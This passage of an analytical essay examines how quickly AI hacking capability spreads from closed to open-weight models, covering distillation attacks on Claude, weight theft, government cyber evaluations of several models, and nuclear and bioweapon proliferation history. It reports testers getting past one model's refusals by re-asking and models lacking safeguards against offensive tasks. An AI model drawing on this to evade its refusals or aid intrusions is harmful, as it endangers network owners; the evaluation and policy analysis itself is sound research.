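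But researchers have often been surprised to find that a model gets worse when trained on a stronger model's outputs. The best models also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The model has to make these attempts itself, and producing them takes most of the computation, so a developer trying to catch up can't replace this stage with text from Claude. Interconnects concludes that distillation helps but is probably not crucial, and that its effect would be hard to express as a number of months.

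Developers can make distillation harder. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence from October suggests that new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three laboratories had together in February, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Both figures assume that distillers don't find a way around the new methods.

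The Alibaba campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, not the restricted Mythos Preview, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distiller can hide thousands of accounts among the customers of a public model, but not among 50 vetted organisations. Glasswing therefore protected Mythos Preview against this kind of copying better than any filter could. It did not protect Anthropic's public models, which had many of the same general skills in weaker form.

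### Stolen and published weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try. The thief has to get past the developer's security and have enough chips to run the model. Once the thief has done both, the developer's safeguards are as useless as they are on an open-weight model.

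Stolen weights are also better material for distillation. In the original technique, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to all possible next words. Companies reveal too few of these probabilities through their interfaces for a follower to do this, but a thief with the weights can calculate them all. The weights don't contain the training recipe, though, so a thief who wants the next model has to steal again or catch up in some other way.

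Amodei told ChinaTalk that he doesn't want China to get a very powerful model by theft or by release. Theft and release have different effects on everyone else, because a state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, while a developer that publishes weights gives the model to anyone who can pay to run it. Running it can be cheap. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4‑Pro, both open-weight models. DeepSeek's model also got less far into the network. It occasionally refused AISI's shorter tasks, but the testers usually got past this by asking again a few times.

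Open-weight release differs from the other channels because a developer must already have a capability before it can publish it. The capability reaches everyone once a developer willing to publish has caught up and released its model. How long that developer waits before releasing it is a business decision. In early 2025, Amodei expected open-weight release to become less common, because companies that begin by giving their models away eventually need to make a profit. Chinese developers were still publishing strong models in the summer of 2026.

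### Why the measured lag is shorter than 15 months

AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills, less than half the 15 months in the example.

The simplest explanation is that followers have more money than the example supposes. With *g* at 6, the formula gives a lag of 4 to 7 months if the first developer spent only 1.8 to 2.8 times as much as the follower. A recent disclosure from Anthropic makes this plausible. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. On the rough assumption that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, and a follower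 with $100 million would have to wait only a little over two months.

The most dangerous models may well have taken more computation to train. Commenting on backslashN's post about the disclosure (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" allows Mythos and Fable to be exceptions. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and would still take 10²⁶ with the best algorithms of late 2026. The highest public estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra, according to Our World in Data, though many of the newest leading models have no estimate.

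The final training run is also a small part of what a leading laboratory spends. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Much of that presumably serves customers, but some pays for the experiments that show how to train a good model cheaply. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. If he is right, a rival that doesn't know Anthropic's methods would need more than 10²⁶ operations to match the same model. Low training costs therefore make a leak of methods more valuable, because a follower who learns the methods can afford to use them.

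They also make spread harder to prevent by law. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train dangerous models. McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

Distillation could also explain part of the difference, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation. A follower that trains on Claude's outputs gets help that the factor of 6 doesn't include. But a smaller gap in budgets is enough to explain the measured lag without distillation, so stopping distillation might lengthen the head start by less than Anthropic's accusations suggest.

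Some of the difference may come from how people measure the lag. AISI counts from the day a closed model comes out, when its developer has already had it for some time. The 4-month figure comes from short, separate tasks. On long simulated attacks, the best open-weight model was nearly 7 months behind, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Interconnects adds that the way Chinese laboratories treat benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. AISI's method is biased in the other direction, because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. The closed models that open-weight models had matched by July (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT‑5.3‑Codex) all came out before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jump that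 followed.

### What restricting a model can stop

By restricting access, a developer can control its own weights and outputs. It can refuse to publish the weights, and with fewer users it can more easily detect anyone using the outputs to train another model. But the weights are on a server whether 50 organisations or 50 million can use the model, so the risk of theft depends mainly on security. The developer can't control rival laboratories, departing employees or the price of chips.

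| Channel | What the follower gets | What the follower pays for | Effect of restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | A similar model of its own | All the research and training | Leaves it untouched |
| Published methods and staff who move | Knowledge of how to train such a model | Salaries and a training run | Leaves it untouched |
| Falling training cost | The same capability for less money | A cheaper training run, after a wait | Leaves it untouched |
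| Distillation | Part of the model's ability | Access, hidden accounts and a training run | Slows it, but the developer's public models remain exposed |
| Theft of weights | The whole model, for the thief | A break-in and chips to run the model | Leaves it largely untouched |
| Open-weight release | The whole model, for everyone | Chips to run the model | Closes it for the developer's own model, but other developers can still publish theirs |

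## Whether AI capability has spread as fast as predicted

Developers have been restricting models and watching others reproduce them since at least 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT‑2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose, but did not publish the full version because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a small version at once and two larger ones in May and August, watching for misuse in between. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that other researchers could reproduce the results, and hoped that a slower release would give people time to discuss the consequences.

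OpenAI was right that the capability would spread. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published a replica of the full GPT‑2 model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full version in November. By then outside researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT‑2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

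The prediction of harm has held up less well than the prediction of spread. No visible wave of GPT‑2 propaganda followed the full release, so delaying it probably didn't prevent much harm. This is weak evidence about later models, because GPT‑2 wrote poorly by their standards and machine-written spam is hard to recognise. But a capability can spread as fast as predicted and still do little damage, though people tend to predict both together.

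### From GPT‑3 to the first reasoning models

Other developers took longer to match OpenAI's next models. OpenAI announced GPT‑3 in May 2020 and sold access to it only through an interface. Two years later, Meta produced OPT‑175B, a model of similar size and ability, but gave its weights only to researchers who applied for them. GPT‑4 came out in March 2023, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, matched it on general benchmarks 16 months later.

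The lag then shortened abruptly. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which had comparable scores in mathematics and coding. This was four months after the preview of o1 and less than seven weeks after its full release.

Epoch AI's estimates of the lag also fell. In November 2024 it estimated that the best open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed models, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated an average lag of about 3 months. Both estimates were for general ability, and cyber skills took longer to spread. When AISI tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it found them 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. Applying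 Epoch AI's 3-month estimate to hacking would therefore have overstated how fast attackers caught up by a factor of two or three.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

OpenAI produced a rival to Mythos Preview in about three weeks. On 30 April 2026 AISI published its results for GPT‑5.5, which completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on the expert-level tasks in AISI's set of shorter tests, GPT‑5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT‑5.4, OpenAI's previous model, 52.4%. The Decoder pointed out that the difference between the first two is within the margin of error. Axios concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

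That conclusion was premature whatever the scores, because OpenAI also vets the people who use its models with fewer safeguards.

The two models were also less alike than they first appeared, because AISI had initially tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT‑5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing participants received the newer version.

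Many of the tests had also become too easy to distinguish the two models. AISI's short tasks include only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT‑5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on tokens. The models may still differ a great deal, but finding out would require harder tests.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, some of them new and harder. Most of them measure how well a model writes exploits. On the combined scale, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT‑5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. So although GPT‑5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview, OpenAI was still four or five months of ordinary progress behind. These estimates are rough, with 90% confidence intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT‑5.5.

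### Whether cheaper models could already find the flaws

There is a weaker case for calling Mythos Preview exceptional at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect extra spending as well as a much better model. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and people who suddenly spend that much on looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any competent tool.

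AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it, so AISLE's claim doesn't establish that a small model could have searched a whole operating system unaided. It does suggest that a patient defender or attacker, running many cheap searches in parallel, could have found some of these flaws without Anthropic's help.

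The maintainers of curl could make a more direct comparison because they had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is a hard test because it is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

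Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That saves people a lot of checking. Epoch AI has no doubt that Mythos Preview is also better at writing exploits.

If this is right, attackers already had much of the ability to find flaws before Project Glasswing began, so Anthropic could not have given defenders a head start on that. It could still give them a head start on writing exploits. An open-weight model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview would be better evidence that this head start had ended than reports of small models that find bugs.

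### Anthropic's forecast and AISI's July study

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027. It did not define "many" or "Mythos-class".

Past trends give similar dates. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend for closed models in April, and open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. Anthropic's forecast allowed for slightly faster spread.

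The figure of 4 to 7 months comes from the study AISI published in July. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks required a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 required one to three years of security experience, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. GLM‑5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4‑Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

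AISI also tested the open-weight models on the 32-step attack, on a simulated network of about 20 machines. GLM‑5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM‑5.2. DeepSeek V4‑Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a leading model at cyber tasks even when new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the best open-weight model available, and others can be further behind.

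The followers arrived late but were cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM‑5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4‑Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could try about 45 times with DeepSeek's model for the price of one attempt with Anthropic's. The extra attempts help a great deal with a step that the model completes occasionally, but not with one that it can never complete.

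AISI acknowledges that it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long operation. The results also apply only to cyber skills, so they can't be used to estimate how soon an open-weight model will match the best closed ones in biology.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model four months ahead of its open-weight follower can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)). At seven months, the ratio is about 2.8. Defenders who use the newer model have that advantage in addition to their head start.

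### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model jointly with AISI and reported that it was better than GLM‑5.2 but well below the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

The largest gap was in writing exploits. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model gets a description of each flaw and earns credit for each stage of an attack that it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM‑5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind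 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%.

Kimi K3 could not finish a single browser exploit, but it did better on the 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM‑5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. In July, this open-weight model completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which Mythos Preview had done in three of ten in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

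Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, came to a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model to solve any of its simulated multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them, and closed models began to solve some in early 2026. K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, which require finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks unreliability over long operations now limits open-weight models more than gaps in their security knowledge do.

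### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later Moonshot had a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* of 23 October, Moonshot AI described the model as a version of K3 with much more training after the initial stage, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot also said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

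In December AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the one in the 32-step attack. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that on the first network, Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, Zero Energy.

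Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes Doing Life as a 23-step attack on a network with antivirus software on every machine. Kimi reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. In the harder version, the model starts outside the network with only a vulnerable website to attack. Each model had ten attempts at that version and twelve at Zero Energy.

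The tests included too few attempts for a close comparison. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and a model that would complete Zero Energy one time in ten has a 28% chance of failing twelve times in a row. The tests do rule out a gap like the one in July, when American models had solved the 32-step attack in as many as 7 of 10 attempts and Kimi K3 had solved it in one.

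Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, but an attacker also has to pay for the failed attempts. If those cost the same, the total cost per success is about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Both are very small compared with the wages of a skilled human intruder.

Moonshot's cut to the training data did not make Kimi refuse any of AISI's tasks, and the institute did not have to modify the model or trick it into helping. Outsiders can't tell whether the cut made Kimi a worse attacker, because they have no version trained on the full data to compare it with. But there are reasons to doubt that such a cut can do much. Mythos Preview's skills came with general gains in coding, which Moonshot was also pursuing. K3.1 Pro is also built on K3, so if Moonshot removed the data only from the later training, the model would have kept much of what K3 had already learned.

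The cut may have had more effect on exploit development, which depends on more specialised knowledge. Faisal notes that AISI's December tests did not cover this skill, in which K3 had been furthest behind and Mythos Preview furthest ahead. The results show that anyone can now download a model that breaks into weakly defended networks about as well as Mythos 5, but they don't show whether any downloadable model can attack a browser as well as Mythos Preview.

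### What it means for one model to match another

General benchmarks would have wrongly suggested that Kimi had caught up. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 in October on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra scored 53. Moonshot's own tests also put Kimi ahead on realistic command-line tasks, by 65.7% to 58.2%. But GPT‑6 Astra can complete Zero Energy, and Kimi has never done so. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. The network has no deliberately planted way in, so they had to find routes that its designers didn't know about.

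Earlier models also came closer to US models in general knowledge than in hacking ability. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K3, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0% on a broad test of academic knowledge, less than a point below GPT‑5. On CVE‑Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, it scored 36.7% and GPT‑5 scored 65.6%. A news report that DeepSeek had drawn level with OpenAI could have been true of academic knowledge and still have badly misled a security officer who relied on it.

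A model that matches another on cyber tests has matched it only under test conditions. AISI's new test networks, like the earlier one, had no human defenders. A model that fails seven times in ten can start again in a simulation, but a bank might notice the first failure and shut the intruder out. Someone attacking thousands of small companies with unmonitored networks would be content with three successes in ten. The tests are therefore a better guide to the danger for small organisations than for large ones.

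Anyone can download the weights of Moonshot AI's largest model, but a hobbyist doesn't own the hardware to run it. The download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A criminal group could rent these chips or pay a company that hosts the model. A host could in principle monitor its customers, as Anthropic does, but nobody can oblige all hosts to do so.

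### How the forecast has done

The lags between closed models and the open models that caught up with them have varied a good deal since 2019.

| Closed model | Open model that caught up | Lag | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑2 (February 2019) | Gokaslan and Cohen's replica | 6 months | Same size and method |
| GPT‑3 (May 2020) | OPT‑175B, for approved researchers | About 2 years | Similar size and benchmark scores |
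| GPT‑4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months | General benchmarks |
| o1 (preview, September 2024) | DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | Mathematics and coding |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM‑5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI's 32-step attack |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM‑5.2 | 4 months | AISI's short cyber tasks |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4½ months, or about 5 to the release of the weights | AISI's new networks |

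Open-weight models lag much less than they did at the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the lag hasn't shrunk steadily since. DeepSeek R1 was only four months behind in January 2025. AISI thinks the gap in cyber skills stayed about the same between July and December 2026. This is surprising because, in that period, open-weight developers had to repeat one of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. On the old trend, that would have taken them until at least March 2027.

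The capability therefore spread sooner than Anthropic forecast. Less than five months after the forecast, Moonshot released a Kimi model comparable to Mythos 5, and it released the weights within about two weeks. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, the model the forecast referred to, so Kimi has presumably passed Mythos Preview on network attacks. The first insiders had about seven months from the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April before this ability became available without controls.

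The forecast also said that other companies "could" release such models without safeguards against misuse, and Moonshot has in effect done so. Anthropic's forecast of "many" companies has not yet come true. Only OpenAI and Moonshot have models close to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had its model before Anthropic made the forecast. This part of the forecast has until June 2027 to come true, though the number of companies hardly matters for defenders.

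A sceptic could still fairly argue that Kimi K3.1 Pro shouldn't be called a Mythos-class model until somebody tests its ability to write exploits. Exploits were Anthropic's chief worry, and Kimi K3 could not finish any in July. An advocate of restriction might reply that K3.1 Pro closed most of the gap in network attacks within three months and could have done the same with exploits. AISI or CAISI could settle this by running ExploitBench on the published weights.

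Meanwhile, the leading models have improved, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of December 2026's closed models during 2027, according to an assessment that Martin quotes. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, counting from AISI's report on the two Astra models, one should complete Zero Energy between April and July.

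## What happened with nuclear weapons, biological weapons, cryptography and software flaws

Forecasts about the spread of AI go back only to 2019, and the most important ones are a few months old. Governments have been predicting the spread of other dangerous capabilities, and trying to slow it, since 1945, so there has been time to see whether those predictions came true.

### The first nuclear rival

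In the autumn of 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials wanted to know how long that would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, knew more than anyone else about what building the bombs required. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves gave three different answers in three months. In September he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and probably closer to 20.

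Some of his own scientists had given a much shorter estimate in June, a month before the first test. The *Franck Report* (1945), which a committee under the physicist James Franck wrote for the secretary of war, suggested that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. The committee thought secrecy would not help for long, because physicists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. It also doubted that cornering the supply of uranium would help much, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had large deposits of its own.

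The United States still tried both to keep nuclear knowledge secret and to control the supply of uranium. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Groves organised the purchase of uranium abroad, and his trust came to control 97% of the world's known supply.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its view that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes the error mostly to the agency's belief that the Soviets were short of uranium. Its analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys. In January 1947 an informant at a German chemical works reported that the plant was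 shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts reasoned that the Soviets could not have that much ore, and kept to their estimate.

Groves made a different mistake in thinking that Soviet industry was too backward to build the plants, and American industrialists encouraged him. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a call to a senior official of the chemical company DuPont, who remembered Soviet mechanics letting machinery "pound itself to death". In 1948 Groves told the readers of a popular magazine that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even if the United States had sent them its complete blueprints. They tested one the next year. They had some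 of the plans, because they had several agents inside the Manhattan Project. Ord (2022) calls the success of this spying dramatic, but Gordin found no sign that Groves took it into account. The Soviets also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer estimates. Groves was too confident because he knew how hard the work had been and how little uranium the Soviets were thought to have. The obstacles he described were real, and slowed the Soviets more than the physics did, but he did not foresee that Stalin would force an impoverished country to overcome them whatever the sacrifice. The scientists who said five years were therefore partly lucky. Many forecasters were also still saying "five years" in 1947 and 1949, without specifying whether they meant a working reactor,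 a first test or a usable stockpile.

Anthropic is in a similar position to Groves, since it knows better than outsiders how hard its models were to build. Its forecast of 6 to 12 months for models like Mythos Preview was also too long, though by much less.

### The wide spread that never came

Once the Soviet Union, Britain and France had the bomb, most experts expected many more countries to follow. In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more might get it within a decade. A month later Kennedy warned the public that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton listed enough candidates to bring the total to about 32 by 1995.

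Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Four had them when Kennedy spoke, and China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined them in the 63 years since. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Forecasters were better at predicting which countries might build nuclear weapons than how many would. McNamara named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, and half of them later built a bomb. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) found that every country that built nuclear weapons had been on at least one forecaster's list beforehand. But most of the countries listed never came close to building them. If all the leading suspects of the previous sixty years had done so, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009.

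Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters confused a country's ability to build nuclear weapons with its desire to build them. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technology to identify 12 countries that could make a few plutonium bombs within five years. That may have been a reasonable estimate of capacity. But Canada, Belgium and Switzerland had no strong reason to build a bomb, which would be expensive and alarm neighbouring countries. West Germany and Japan had more reason, but the United States had promised to defend them. Yusuf considers such guarantees one of the most important influences on how quickly nuclear weapons spread. From 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty added a legal promise not to build nuclear weapons, with inspections to check compliance.

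According to Yusuf, none of the projections he surveyed disputed that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread, and even the optimists hoped only to slow the process. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries with the means and motive to build nuclear explosives, and advised that the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". American pressure ended the programmes of two of the ten, South Korea's within about a year and Taiwan's by 1988. Of the other eight, only Pakistan and South Africa ever built a bomb. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts shared a view of nuclear history that limited the policies they could imagine, so they debated how fast and how hard to pursue the old ones.

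In Kennedy's defense, his warning may have helped to prevent what he warned of. Yusuf thinks that intelligence forecasts may well have encouraged Kennedy and his successor to pursue arms control. If so, the forecasts were useful only because spread was not inevitable. A government that took "inevitable" literally would have had no reason to negotiate the treaty. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful.

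The two nuclear forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. The Soviet Union got the bomb years before officials expected, but far fewer countries followed than forecast. Someone who had concluded from 1949 that experts underestimate spread would have been badly wrong about the next seventy years. The difference was mainly one of motive. The Soviet Union had the strongest reason to match the United States and would sacrifice almost anything to do so, while most of the other countries could do without a bomb.

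### Biological weapons and the skill that documents leave out

Biological weapons ought to have spread more easily than nuclear ones. Dangerous microbes exist in nature, much of the equipment is also used in medicine and brewing, and scientists publish their methods. Since the 1980s, each advance in biotechnology has led analysts to warn that people with little training would soon be able to make such weapons.

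The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing or holding biological weapons, though it has no inspectors. A group of exporting countries controls sales of certain equipment and microbes. American laboratories that work with the most dangerous agents must register, and their staff must pass background checks.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* includes long extracts on how little five programmes got for their money.

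| Programme | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | About $35 billion | Bombs filled with several natural agents; work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal with half a dozen agents and no missiles to deliver them |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents |
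| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully put into words. Scientists may handle a culture in a way that keeps it alive without noticing what they do differently. Other people learn this by working beside them, and lose it if they stop practising. A team also has what she calls communal knowledge, which its members share but none has in full, and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Such knowledge is especially important in work with microbes, because they mutate, die or pick up contamination, and a method that works in a flask may fail in a large tank.

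The best evidence is a Soviet attempt to transfer an anthrax weapon between two of the government's own facilities. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how the Russian institute that had designed the weapon sent full protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work there. It then needed three more years of testing to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. The whole transfer took five years and produced a weapon different from the original, even though the people involved were professionals with state funding and no need to hide from the police.

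Groves made almost the same argument about blueprints, and he was wrong. The Soviets also needed more than plans, but they had a whole state's resources for acquiring the missing skill. The need for tacit knowledge delays a government that is willing to pay for years of trial and error, and may stop a small group that isn't. Nuclear smuggling fits this pattern too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya centrifuges and a bomb design, but Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having come close to a bomb.

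There are reasons not to rely too much on the record of failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts no past programme as completely successful, but this is a demanding standard. Anthrax from the Soviet programme killed at least 66 people when it escaped from a plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a terrorist might be satisfied with a weapon that an army would reject. Very few groups have tried to make such weapons, and Aum made at least one mistake that had little to do with tacit knowledge. Later analysis indicated that its anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, which a competent adviser could have told the group. The *Notes* recommend Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book but reject her confidence that these barriers will largely survive future biotechnology, and disagree with her opposition to restricting publication.

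Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the same reasoning to AI. She argues that step-by-step instructions from a model are still explicit knowledge, and that a beginner can't tell when they are wrong. She is right that reading doesn't teach manual skills. But a model can answer questions about a failed experiment, which a written protocol can't do, and wrong answers become less of a danger as models improve. Her objection about the later stages seems likely to hold for longer. Someone who has grown a microbe still has to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and disperse it, and each stage requires different skills.

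### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The investigation eventually led to an American government laboratory, although the letters praised Allah and threatened death to America.

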